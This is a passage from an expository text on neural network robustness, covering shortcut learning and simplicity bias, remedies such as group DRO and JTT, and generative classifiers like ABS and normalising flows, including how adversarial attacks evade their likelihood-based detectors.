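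When the same architecture was trained on a stylised version of ImageNet, in which textures no longer matched the objects, it learned to rely on shape. So the preference for texture comes from the data as well as from the design of the network. Texture is still a valid clue, because elephants do have elephant skin. It becomes a shortcut only if the network ignores everything else and is later tested on drawings, statues or objects in unusual lighting.

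### Why training favours easy features

More than one rule fits the pictures of stars and moons. In Waterbirds, however, the bird predicts the label more reliably than the background does, so a network that minimised the error over all possible rules would use the bird. To explain why trained networks still rely on the background, researchers look at the order in which gradient descent learns features.

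*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this order with artificial inputs made of several coordinates, each sufficient to predict the label. One coordinate is simple, with a single threshold separating the classes. The others are complex, with the classes alternating in five bands, so a classifier needs several thresholds. After training, the researchers shuffled the simple coordinate so that it carried no information about the label. The networks then performed at chance, although the complex coordinates still determined the label. When the researchers instead shuffled all the complex coordinates, the networks still scored every example of one class above every example of the other. Increasing the number of complex coordinates did not change these results.

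This preference for the simplest sufficient feature is called simplicity bias. The evidence for such an extreme form comes mainly from constructed datasets. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the same test cannot be run on ordinary photographs because nobody has a general definition of a "feature". They rigorously defined the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

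The cross-entropy loss provides a mechanism. With two classes, the gradient from a training example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Once the network classifies an example correctly and confidently, that example has almost no further influence on the weights. Suppose that in 1,000 pictures of birds, the bird's shape always agrees with the label and the background agrees in 990, but shape is harder to compute. If the network first learns to classify confidently by background, the remaining 10 pictures provide most of the gradient for learning shape.

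1. At the start p is 0.5 for every picture. Each contributes 0.5 to the gradient that would teach the network about shape, which makes 500 in total.
2. The network learns the background first. The best it can do with the background alone is to give 99% probability to the label that usually goes with it.
3. The 990 typical pictures now contribute 0.01 each and the ten exceptions 0.99 each, so the total is 19.8. The signal for learning shape has fallen by 96%.
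4. A large network can remove the remaining loss by memorising the ten exceptions from details peculiar to each picture. After that there is hardly any gradient left.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrated it on two classes of points in a plane. When a straight line could not quite separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. A slight shift of the points made the horizontal coordinate enough to separate the classes, and the network then used only that coordinate. Longer training, a penalty on large weights, dropout and a different optimiser did not change the outcome.

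Sagawa and colleagues' results on Waterbirds fit the last step well. Their ResNet-50 classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but only 60.0% of new images in its worst group. With a strong penalty on large weights, which made memorising harder, worst-group accuracy was 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing. Starvation was still incomplete, because a network that used only the background would have got nearly all the worst-group images wrong. The ResNet-50 had already learned about objects from ImageNet, whereas Li and colleagues trained networks from scratch and got a worst-group accuracy of 32.2% with ordinary training.

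*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can harm some groups if one group's examples are more complex for the network than another's, even when all groups are equally common and there is no obvious shortcut.

### Confidence far from the training data

A network that meets unfamiliar data would do less damage if its confidence fell along with its accuracy. Hein and colleagues' theorem about scaled-up inputs gives a reason not to expect this. As an example, consider a ReLU network with two inputs and two classes, A and B, whose score for A exceeds its score for B by

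max(0, x₁) − 2 · max(0, x₂ − 3)

Start at the input (1, 1) and multiply it by larger and larger factors.

| Factor | Difference in scores | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A, 73% |
| 3 | 3 | A, 95% |
| 6 | 0 | A or B, 50% each |
| 10 | −4 | B, 98% |
| 20 | −14 | B, 99.9999% |

Once the factor k passes 3, the second unit is active and the difference is 6 − k, which keeps falling as k grows. The network is unsure near k = 6 and then becomes increasingly confident in the other class. The calculation doesn't depend on where the training data were, so if they all lay near (1, 1), the network would be most confident far from all of them.

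This explains why a network's confidence is not a reliable sign of whether an input is unfamiliar. It doesn't explain why accuracy falls at a new hospital, because slides from there have pixel values in the usual range.

### Remedies for discriminative networks

If rare groups suffer because they contribute little to the average loss, an obvious remedy is to give them more weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) does this by minimising the largest of the groups' average losses instead of the overall average. It requires a group label for every training example, such as the background behind each bird. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The task on CelebA is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images.

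| Dataset | Penalty on large weights | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong | 37.8% | 86.7% |

With the standard penalty, a large network can memorise the training set. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so group DRO has nothing to correct. With the strong penalty, the network can't fit every group well, and ordinary training favours the common ones. Stopping training early worked about as well as the strong penalty.

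Group labels are often unavailable, because nobody has identified the shortcut. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network briefly, treats the examples with high loss as likely exceptions, and gives them more weight when it trains another. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one for the same purpose. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on data balanced so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. It can help only if the earlier layers have learned the core feature.

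Li and colleagues tested all of these in 2025 without giving them any information about the shortcuts, so DFR could balance the classes but not the groups. The table gives accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the other datasets. CivilComments contains online comments to classify as toxic or harmless, grouped by the demographic identities they mention.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Camelyon17 | CivilComments |
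|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2% | 50.5% | 78.3% | 53.3% |
| LfF | 28.9% | 34.0% | 66.3% | 49.4% |
| JTT | 32.9% | 42.1% | 65.8% | 55.6% |
| DFR, classes balanced | 31.6% | 68.9% | 78.3% | 58.1% |

Balancing the classes on CelebA brought the only large improvement. LfF did much worse than ordinary training on CelebA, and both LfF and JTT did much worse on Camelyon17. The test was hard for these methods. Li and colleagues were comparing them with their own generative classifier, trained every network from scratch, and chose settings by in-distribution accuracy. Still, someone who does not know which shift to expect has to choose settings in much the same way.

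Invariance penalties use data from several sources, such as different hospitals, to discourage features that behave differently between sources. CORAL penalises differences between sources in the means and covariances of a network's features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features for which the best linear classifier differs between sources. On Camelyon17, *WILDS* reports 70.3% accuracy for ordinary training, 68.4% for group DRO, 64.2% for IRM and 59.5% for CORAL, though repeated runs varied by six to eight points. All three methods helped on CivilComments, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. On the other datasets, they improved performance slightly at best and often reduced it. Beery and colleagues had also tried a method of this type on their camera-trap images and saw no improvement.

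Training on more varied data has the best record of improving robustness to natural shifts, but the evidence is mixed. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, many designed for robustness, and found that extra data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts. The gains were small on new test sets for the standard ImageNet classes. A network trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, and one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.2. On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, the best model trained on extra data gained 29.1 points. Training on only part of ImageNet did not change effective robustness, so the variety of the data seems to matter more than the amount.

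CLIP takes this approach further by training on a large and varied collection of captioned images. Li and colleagues wrote that no other approach had made significant progress, and that this one works by making everything in-distribution. If that is right, CLIP recognises sketches well because its training data contains many of them, and it is still weak on kinds of images that the data lacks. Geirhos and colleagues had warned that even very large datasets contain shortcuts.

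The largest vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to place on these scales. The scores in the tables come from much smaller networks, and measuring effective robustness requires knowing which data are new to a model. That is difficult when its training data come from much of the web. Researchers still test for shifts with specialised images. *WildIng* (2026), a model for recognising wildlife in unfamiliar regions, uses Beery and colleagues' pictures from the American Southwest and others from the African savanna.

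### Do the two failures have a common cause?

Simplicity bias is one possible cause of this drop in accuracy. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, the researchers who demonstrated the extreme form of the bias proposed it as a root cause of both adversarial vulnerability and reliance on spurious correlations. A network that uses one feature and ignores the rest fails when that feature stops predicting the label, whether because an attacker changed the input or because the data come from a new location.

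A feature can be vulnerable to attack yet reliable under a natural shift. In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem, the vulnerable classifier averages 10,000 weak entries, so its vulnerability does not come from relying on too few features. It would stay accurate on any new data in which those entries kept their weak correlation with the label. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues isolated in CIFAR-10 also predicted labels on a re-collected test set. Other features are hard to attack but unreliable under a natural shift. For example, a water background is a poor guide to which bird is in front of it, but changing each colour value by up to 8/255 will not make the water look like a forest.

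Adversarial training does not seem to make networks more accurate on new data than their standard accuracy predicts, which suggests that adversarial examples and poor out-of-distribution generalisation have different causes. Recht and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on newly collected images. Its accuracy was almost exactly what the trend for ordinary networks predicted from its accuracy on the original test set. Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between effective robustness to PGD attacks and effective robustness on the re-collected ImageNet test set.

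Adversarial training does help with some shifts. Taori and colleagues scored networks on the worst of several neighbouring video frames that look alike to people. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such dataset and 4.9 on another, but most ordinary networks still did better on the worst frames because they were more accurate overall. On ImageNet-R, however, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and also scored 5.7 points higher than its counterpart without the defence. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already broken still made predictions steadier under common disturbances, such as small shifts in position or brightness.

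A plausible explanation for these exceptions is that neighbouring frames differ by small changes, and a painting or sculpture lacks much of the fine texture of a photograph, so a network that depends less on faint patterns has an advantage on both. Adversarial training does not penalise a network for using a background, a hospital's stain or any other shortcut too large for the permitted perturbations to alter.

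## Analysis by synthesis on handwritten digits

The first strong evidence that a generative classifier can resist adversarial examples came in 2018, on MNIST. The classifier was based on analysis by synthesis, an idea from theories of perception that is older than deep learning. It means recognising something by guessing its cause, working out what that cause would look like, and comparing the result with the input. Alan Yuille and Daniel Kersten's *Vision as Bayesian inference* (2006) applied this to human vision, proposing that quick cues in the image suggest candidate explanations, which a generative model then checks.

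The classifier in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) was inspired by the many feedback connections between areas of the human visual cortex. The function of these connections is still largely unclear, but Schott and colleagues suggested that they might serve as a consistency check. If a first pass through the network misclassifies a slightly altered cat as a bus, a generative pass in the other direction could reveal that the picture contains no bus features. This is a guess about the brain, and the classifier does not copy the cortex's wiring, so the case for it depends on how well it works.

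### The variational autoencoder

A generative classifier for digits needs a model of p(x|y) over 784 correlated pixels. Schott and colleagues used variational autoencoders, which treat each image as the product of a short list of hidden numbers, the latent code z. For handwritten 4s, the code might capture slant and stroke thickness, though training decides what the numbers mean. A network called the decoder turns a code into an image G(z). The codes follow a standard normal distribution p(z), and the density of an image is an average over all of them:

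p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a deep decoder. Averaging over random codes is inefficient, because almost all of them produce images unlike x. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes a distribution q(z|x) of codes that are likely to have produced x. Multiplying and dividing by q turns the integral into an average over the encoder's proposals. Since the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality),

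log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where E averages over codes drawn from q. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. If the decoder models x as G(z) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then log p(x|z) is −‖x − G(z)‖²/2σ² plus a constant, so the term is higher when the decoded image G(z) is closer to x in Euclidean distance.

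The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution over latent codes is from the standard normal distribution. For one latent number with mean μ and standard deviation s, it equals ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²). With s = 0.5, the penalty is 0.8 at μ = 1 and 4.8 at μ = 3. Without this term, the model could explain an odd image with an extremely unusual code without being penalised.

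Training adjusts both networks to raise the average bound. The bound falls short of log p(x) by the divergence between the encoder's distribution of codes given x and the true one. This gap can differ between classes, so a classifier that compares bounds only approximates Bayes' rule.

### One autoencoder per digit

The ABS model (for "analysis by synthesis") consists of ten variational autoencoders, one trained on the images of each digit, with eight latent numbers each. The encoder is an ordinary neural network that small perturbations can mislead, so Schott and colleagues used it only during training. At test time the model classifies an image as follows:

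1. For each digit, it draws 10,000 random codes and computes the bound for each one.
2. It takes the best code and improves it with 20 steps of gradient descent, changing the code and leaving the image alone.
3. It compares the ten resulting bounds and chooses the digit with the highest.

The score for digit y is thus approximately

ℓ_y(x) = max over z of [ −‖x − G_y(z)‖²/2σ² − KL(N(z, s²) ‖ N(0, 1)) ] + constant

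where s is now a fixed width. Classifying one image takes 100,000 evaluations of the bound and 200 gradient steps.

Unlike an ordinary network, a classifier that uses this score has a built-in lower bound on the size of the perturbation needed to change its label. Suppose the nearest "4" the model can generate is at an L2 distance of 4 from the input, and the nearest "9" is at a distance of 7. A perturbation of length ε can increase the first distance to at most 4 + ε and reduce the second to no less than 7 − ε. If we ignore the divergence term, the label cannot change while ε is below 1.5.

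Schott and colleagues used this reasoning, with the divergence term included, to derive lower bounds on robustness to L2 and L∞ perturbations. The bounds would be guarantees only if the search always found the best code. If it misses a closer "9", the calculation overestimates how large a perturbation an attacker needs.

A variant, binary ABS, first sets every pixel to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Almost all pixels in MNIST are already close to black or white, so most can change by nearly 0.5 without affecting the classifier. Schott and colleagues also multiplied each class's bound by a constant close to 1, chosen to improve accuracy on the training set. This discriminative adjustment raised the accuracy of binary ABS to 99%.

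### Results under three norms

To measure robustness, Schott and colleagues attacked each model in many ways and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Some attacks used gradients, while others, such as the Boundary Attack, needed only the predicted label. The table gives, for each norm, the accuracy that remained after all the attacks.

| Model | Clean | L2, 1.5 | L∞, 0.3 | L0, 12 pixels |
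|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Convolutional network, binarised input | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

ABS is far ahead under L2, and both versions are far ahead under L0. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained on L∞ perturbations, failed after a median of four changed pixels, compared with nine for the plain network. The Boundary Attack fooled it at a median L2 distance of 1.4, which confirms that PGD, with a median above 5, had overestimated its robustness. According to the published abstract of *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, the network also classifies unrecognisable images with high certainty.

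Schott and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art robustness for their approach under all three norms, but no single model in the table achieves it. ABS keeps only 8% accuracy under L∞. A change of 0.3 in every pixel has an L2 length of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, more than three times the median L2 perturbation that fooled ABS (2.3). A classifier that compares Euclidean distances has little defence against such a large change.

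Binarisation fixes this but reduces L2 robustness. An attacker can now flip a pixel from black to white by changing it by about 0.5 instead of 1, so an L2 limit of 1.5 allows about nine complete flips instead of two. Most of the gain under L∞ comes from binarisation, not generative modelling, since binarisation alone raised a plain network from 0% to 64%. Binarisation also depends on the images being nearly black and white.

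Binary ABS had a larger median L∞ perturbation than Mądry and colleagues' network (0.44 against 0.34), and Schott and colleagues pointed out that this network was trained for the usual limit of 0.3. The nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar training image, kept 53% accuracy under L2 attacks, more than the adversarially trained network. Comparing inputs with examples of each class, real or generated, may therefore account for much of ABS's advantage.

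The perturbations also looked different. Those that fooled the plain network were almost invisible, and those that fooled Mądry and colleagues' network were visible but mostly meaningless. Many of those that fooled ABS made the digit look like something between the original and the wrong answer, which a person might find ambiguous.

### Did ABS hide its gradients?

Backpropagation cannot run through ABS in the usual way, because the label depends on a search over codes. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give the model an unfair advantage. They therefore estimated gradients numerically, by changing pixels slightly and recording the effect on the scores. They also designed an attack for ABS, called Latent Descent:

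1. Run the search and find the wrong digit with the highest bound.
2. Move the input 1% of the way towards the image that this digit's decoder produced.
3. Repeat until the label changes, then search back towards the original for the smallest change that still works.

Danskin's theorem, which also underlies adversarial training, lets an attacker differentiate the maximum in ℓ_y by holding the best code fixed. The gradient is then (G_y(z) − x)/σ², so the score of a wrong digit c gains on that of the right digit y fastest in the direction G_c(z_c) − G_y(z_y). To turn a 4 into a 9, the attacker adds ink where the generated 9 has it and removes ink where only the generated 4 has it, which would explain why the perturbations resemble the other digit. As long as the right decoder reproduces the input well, x is close to G_y(z_y), and Latent Descent moves in nearly this direction. The attack is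 therefore well aimed, although a version that used the exact formula and adapted it to each norm might do better.

At an L2 limit of 1.5, a multi-step attack with estimated gradients left ABS with 87% accuracy, the Boundary Attack left 83%, and all the attacks together left 80%. For Mądry and colleagues' network, the corresponding gradient attack left 88% and the Boundary Attack only 37%, which suggests that its gradients are much less reliable than those of ABS. ABS probably does resist small L2 changes, but 80% is likely a slight overestimate of its robust accuracy, since combining the attacks lowered accuracy further than any single attack did.

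Jonas Rauber, one of the model's designers, later rewrote the software. In his notes, which the software directory Ecosyste.ms lists under *Analysis by Synthesis*, he says he tried carefully to reproduce all the results but does not guarantee that the two versions are equivalent. His rewrite makes the model easier to check but is not an independent evaluation.

### A comparison with human judgements

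Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, tested ABS independently, by asking whether it makes the same judgements as people. They took two models, A and B, and two digits, such as 7 and 3. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels to raise the score

min{ p_A(7|x), 1 − p_A(3|x), p_B(3|x), 1 − p_B(7|x) }

The score is high only if A is confident that the image contains a 7 and no 3, and B is confident that it contains a 3 and no 7. At least one model must then disagree with a person who looks at the image.

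They did this for every pair among nine MNIST models, including ordinary networks, two adversarially trained ones, ABS, and a simpler generative classifier that places a small bell curve around every training image. Thirty people then rated how probable each digit class was for 720 of the resulting images and 100 ordinary MNIST images.

When both models were discriminative, the images were usually meaningless to people, though those made with an L2-trained network showed traces of digits. Pairing a discriminative model with ABS almost always produced a recognisable digit, which matched how ABS had classified the image. ABS predicted the human ratings best of all nine models, but no model explained them fully.

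Golan and colleagues also tested other explanations for the result. Ten separate discriminative networks, one per digit as in ABS, did not match people better than a single network. Training a network on many images without digits did not stop it from finding digits in meaningless patterns. Features from a network trained on ImageNet photographs did not outperform ABS.

This experiment also gives evidence on whether ABS hides its gradients. Golan and colleagues estimated gradients numerically for all the MNIST models, and their search made ABS confident in a chosen digit, usually by producing an image that looked like that digit. If ABS's scores gave an attacker no useful direction, the search should have failed. But the images started as noise and changed a great deal, so the experiment doesn't measure how small a perturbation can fool ABS.

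### Deep Bayes classifiers

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma built generative "deep Bayes" classifiers that keep the encoder at test time and average over ten codes it produces for each class. This takes much less computation than the search in ABS, but it lets an attacker compute exact gradients by differentiating the classifier directly.

They compared seven ways to connect the image x, the code z and the label y. Four are generative. The image depends on both the code and the label in the "fully connected" versions, and on the label only through the code in the "bottleneck" versions. The other three produce the label from the image, the code or both, and two of these contain no usable model of p(x). The table gives the accuracy of the four generative versions on MNIST at an L∞ limit of 0.3. The momentum attack is a variant of PGD that carries part of each step's direction into the next.

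| Model | Structure | PGD | Momentum attack | PGD on a substitute network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z,y) | 7.7% | 9.0% | 61.9% |
| GFY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z,y) | 5.5% | 6.7% | 56.4% |
| GBZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z) | 30.8% | 5.0% | 66.8% |
| GBY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z) | 8.9% | 1.5% | 68.5% |

White-box attacks did much better than attacks transferred from a substitute, so these models do not seem to mask their gradients. Li and colleagues concluded that generative classifiers are generally more robust than discriminative ones, and two of their three discriminative versions already failed against single-step attacks at a limit of 0.2. But the accuracies in the table are far below the 88% that adversarial training achieved. GBZ's lead under PGD also disappears under the momentum attack. ABS has the same structure as GFY, and its 8% under L∞ is close to GFY's result, so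 exact gradients might not have changed that figure much. Under L2 attacks, many successful perturbations again produced ambiguous digits, such as 4s that resemble 9s.

Li and colleagues used detection as a second defence. Besides rejecting images with a low p(x), they rejected an image if log p(x, y) was unusually low for the predicted label y, because a cat image altered so that the classifier labels it a dog should still be improbable as an image of a dog. A third test compared the classifier's output probabilities with their average for the predicted class. They set each threshold to reject 5% of clean images.

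An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it too. Li and colleagues added a penalty to PGD for exceeding the threshold on log p(x, y), and accounted for the random choice of codes. The table shows the result for GBZ on MNIST at an L∞ limit of 0.2. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Weight on fooling the detector | Accuracy | Successful attacks detected | Images both misclassified and undetected |
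|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

They took this as evidence that the attack cannot defeat the classifier and the detector together, because detection falls only as accuracy rises. But with a weight of 1, the attack defeats both on more than a fifth of the images. An attacker could also try every weight on each image and keep whichever works. The detector still helps, since the first attack would succeed on 64.5% of images without it.

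The detector was much less useful on photographs. When the task was to distinguish CIFAR-10 airplanes from frogs, the combined attack, at a limit of 0.1, reduced GBZ's accuracy to about 60% and GBY's to about 30%. Detection rates were about 6% for GBZ and 1% for GBY. Li and colleagues suspected that the attack had exploited a flaw in the model's density estimate, and they blamed the decoder's reliance on squared pixel differences, which work poorly for natural images.

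For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, they therefore trained the generative classifiers on features instead of pixels. The features were activations from a middle or late layer of VGG16, an ordinary network with 93.6% accuracy. Clean accuracy stayed at about 90%, and the combined models were clearly more robust to white-box L∞ attacks than VGG16 alone. Features from the middle layer worked better than those from the late one. But a discriminative network still computes the features, and the generative classifiers measure only how plausible those features are. If an attacker can slightly change a picture of a cat so that it produces the features of a typical dog, the generative classifiers cannot detect the change.

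## Why likelihood models lost their robustness on photographs

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's detector worked well on digits but hardly at all on pictures of airplanes and frogs. They blamed a decoder that compares images pixel by pixel. If they were right, a better density model should have restored the robustness. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) tried much better density models in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, but these also failed on photographs.

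They mainly used normalising flows. A normalising flow is a chain of invertible layers f that turns an image x into a code z = f(x) of the same length, where the codes follow a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. The density of an image is then exactly

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x.

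A typical layer of a flow copies half of its input unchanged and uses that half to compute a scale and a shift for each number in the other half. The layer is easy to invert because the copied half still determines the scales and shifts, and its log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. Fetaya and colleagues turned a flow into a classifier by giving each class its own Gaussian in the space of codes and applying Bayes' rule.

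### A nearly perfect model that fails

One might hope that a sufficiently accurate density model has to be robust. Its confident mistakes should fill only a small volume, so few inputs should lie near one. In many dimensions this reasoning fails, because enlarging a set slightly can multiply its volume enormously. Fetaya and colleagues built a counterexample from nested spheres with two equally common classes:

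- Class 0 nearly always lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1 + Δ. With a small probability λ₁ it lies in the ball inside that shell.
- Class 1 nearly always lies in a distant shell between radius 2 and radius 3. With an even smaller probability λ₂ it lies in the same inner ball.

The points are spread evenly within each region. The model describes class 1 perfectly, but for class 0 it spreads the probability evenly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ. This is almost correct, since nearly all of that ball's volume is in the thin shell. With Δ = 0.1 and 784 dimensions, as in MNIST, the inner ball has 1/1.1⁷⁸⁴ of the whole ball's volume, or about 3.5 × 10⁻³³.

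In the inner ball, the true probability of class 0 is λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), while the model's is 1/(1 + λ₂ · 1.1⁷⁸⁴). The model therefore gives class 1 the higher probability there whenever λ₂ exceeds about 10⁻³². If λ₁ is 10⁻⁴ and λ₂ is 10⁻⁶, an input in the inner ball belongs to class 0 with 99% probability, but the model gives class 1 a probability of almost 1. Even so, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the true distribution is about 0.003 nats (units of the natural logarithm) in one direction and 0.00005 in the other.

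An attack on this model moves an input of class 0 from the thin shell towards the centre by at most 0.1. This changes the model's answer but not the input's true class. The model also assigns the moved input a density more than 10²⁶ times higher, so a check for low likelihood accepts it. The attack works on almost half of all inputs, although the formal proof guarantees only that it works on more than a third.

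All the mistakes lie in a region that contains about one input in 20,000, so they hardly affect the divergence. The example shows that an accurate density model isn't necessarily robust, though photographs may not be arranged this way.

### What a label is worth

A more practical problem is the training objective. Maximum likelihood minimises the average of

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

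With logarithms to base 2, this is the number of bits that an ideal compressor based on the model would need to store the image and its label. A model that ignores the image and gives each of C classes the same probability pays log C for the label, which is 3.3 bits for ten classes. Fetaya and colleagues' most accurate flow for CIFAR-10 needed 3.53 bits per dimension, or about 10,800 bits per image. (They added channels of noise to the images, so their figures are not exactly comparable with others.)

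Maximum likelihood training does little to make a model learn the classes well. Predicting the label perfectly reduces the total loss by at most 0.03%, about as much as improving the description of the pixels by 0.001 bits per dimension. Confident predictions are also risky, since giving the correct label a probability of one in a million adds 20 bits to the loss.

Trained by maximum likelihood alone, the flow classified 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Giving the label term about 3,000 times more weight raised this to 83.2%, and reserving a small part of the code for the label raised it to 84.0%. The last version described images slightly worse, at 3.53 bits per dimension instead of 3.47, a loss of about 180 bits per image, which is over fifty times the information in the label. On MNIST, the same design reached 99.3% accuracy. PixelCNN++, which predicts an image one pixel at a time,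 showed the same conflict between classifying and describing images. It had 25.5% accuracy at 3.05 bits per dimension, and 85.8% at 3.34 once the label term had a large weight.

The small value of the label also makes a wrong label hard to detect. For a classifier to give one of ten classes a probability of 0.99999, it is enough that the log-likelihood under that class exceeds each of the others by

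log 10 + log(0.99999/0.00001) ≈ 14 nats

(Fetaya and colleagues give this gap as about 6, its value in base-10 logarithms.) The log-likelihood of a CIFAR-10 image is around −7,500 nats, and more than a fifth of the test images were at least roughly 1,000 nats below that. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" is only slightly less likely than the same picture with the right label, so it doesn't stand out from the ordinary variation between images. This would explain why Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's test for an unusually low log p(x, y) was of so little use on photographs.

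### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

Fetaya and colleagues combined each flow with a detector that rejects low-likelihood images, and attacked the combination in two ways. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients to search for a small L2 perturbation that changes the label, and they added a penalty for images the detector would reject. The Boundary Attack uses only the model's decisions. It starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. For this attack, they treated "rejected" as an eleventh class and started from a real image of another class, because the detector rejects every random starting image.

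The table gives the share of attacks that changed the label and escaped detection.

| Attack | Target | MNIST, L2 1.5 | CIFAR-10, L2 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | Classifier only | 1% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Classifier and detector | 14% | 3% |
| Boundary Attack | Classifier only | 36% | 72% |
| Boundary Attack | Classifier and detector | 0% | 100% |

The adapted Boundary Attack always succeeded on CIFAR-10 with perturbations about a quarter of the usual L2 limit, even though the detector was strict enough to reject 21% of real test images. It always failed on MNIST, but the MNIST model is not safe, because the ordinary Boundary Attack escaped detection on 36% of images. The ordinary attack can pass through images the detector would reject, while the adapted one must stay among accepted images throughout.

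On CIFAR-10, the gradient attack did far worse than an attack that uses only the model's decisions, which is a familiar sign of gradient masking. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma had not used the Boundary Attack, so they may have overestimated the robustness of their models on photographs.

Fetaya and colleagues investigated why the two datasets differ by blending pairs of real images from different classes in varying proportions. On MNIST, the likelihood dropped between the two originals, and the detector accepted every blend for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, the blends were slightly more likely on average than the real photographs, and the detector accepted all the blends of 1,179 pairs. An attacker can therefore go from a picture of a dog to a picture of a truck without passing through any image to which the model assigns a low likelihood.

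The researchers suspected that the cause was the amount of detail unrelated to the class. Most pixels of an MNIST image are easy to predict from its label, whereas photographs of cats still vary in pose, position and background. To test this, they replaced the black background of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The flow still classified 98% of the resulting images correctly, but it again assigned blends of them a higher likelihood than the originals, so the failure can occur even when classification is easy.

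### Higher likelihood for the wrong dataset

Density models can also fail to detect unaltered images from outside their training distribution. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10. It averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Fewer bits mean higher density, so a typical house number received a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than a typical CIFAR-10 image. PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders showed the same problem.

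The same reversal occurred when the researchers trained on pictures of clothing and tested on MNIST digits, and when they trained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10. It did not occur in the other direction, as a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than it gave house numbers. Averaging five models made no difference. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

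Nalisnick and colleagues traced much of this to variance. Under a one-dimensional standard normal model, data with mean 0 and variance v have an average log density of −½ log 2π − v/2, which is higher for smaller v. Data with the same mean as the training data but less variance therefore get a higher average log density. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average colour values as CIFAR-10 images, but 11% to 21% less variance in each colour channel.

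Their derivation is a local approximation and covers only flows whose determinant is the same for every image. But it correctly predicts that fading a picture towards grey raises its likelihood. It may also explain the results for blended images, since averaging two unrelated images halves their variance.

*The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) attributes misleading results on SVHN to a distribution mismatch in the dataset. That mismatch can't explain the reversals between pairs of datasets that don't include SVHN.

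### Correcting the likelihood score

Several researchers have kept the density models but changed how they score images. A typicality test rejects images whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but random draws nearly always land about 55 units away, so the test would reject a point at the centre.

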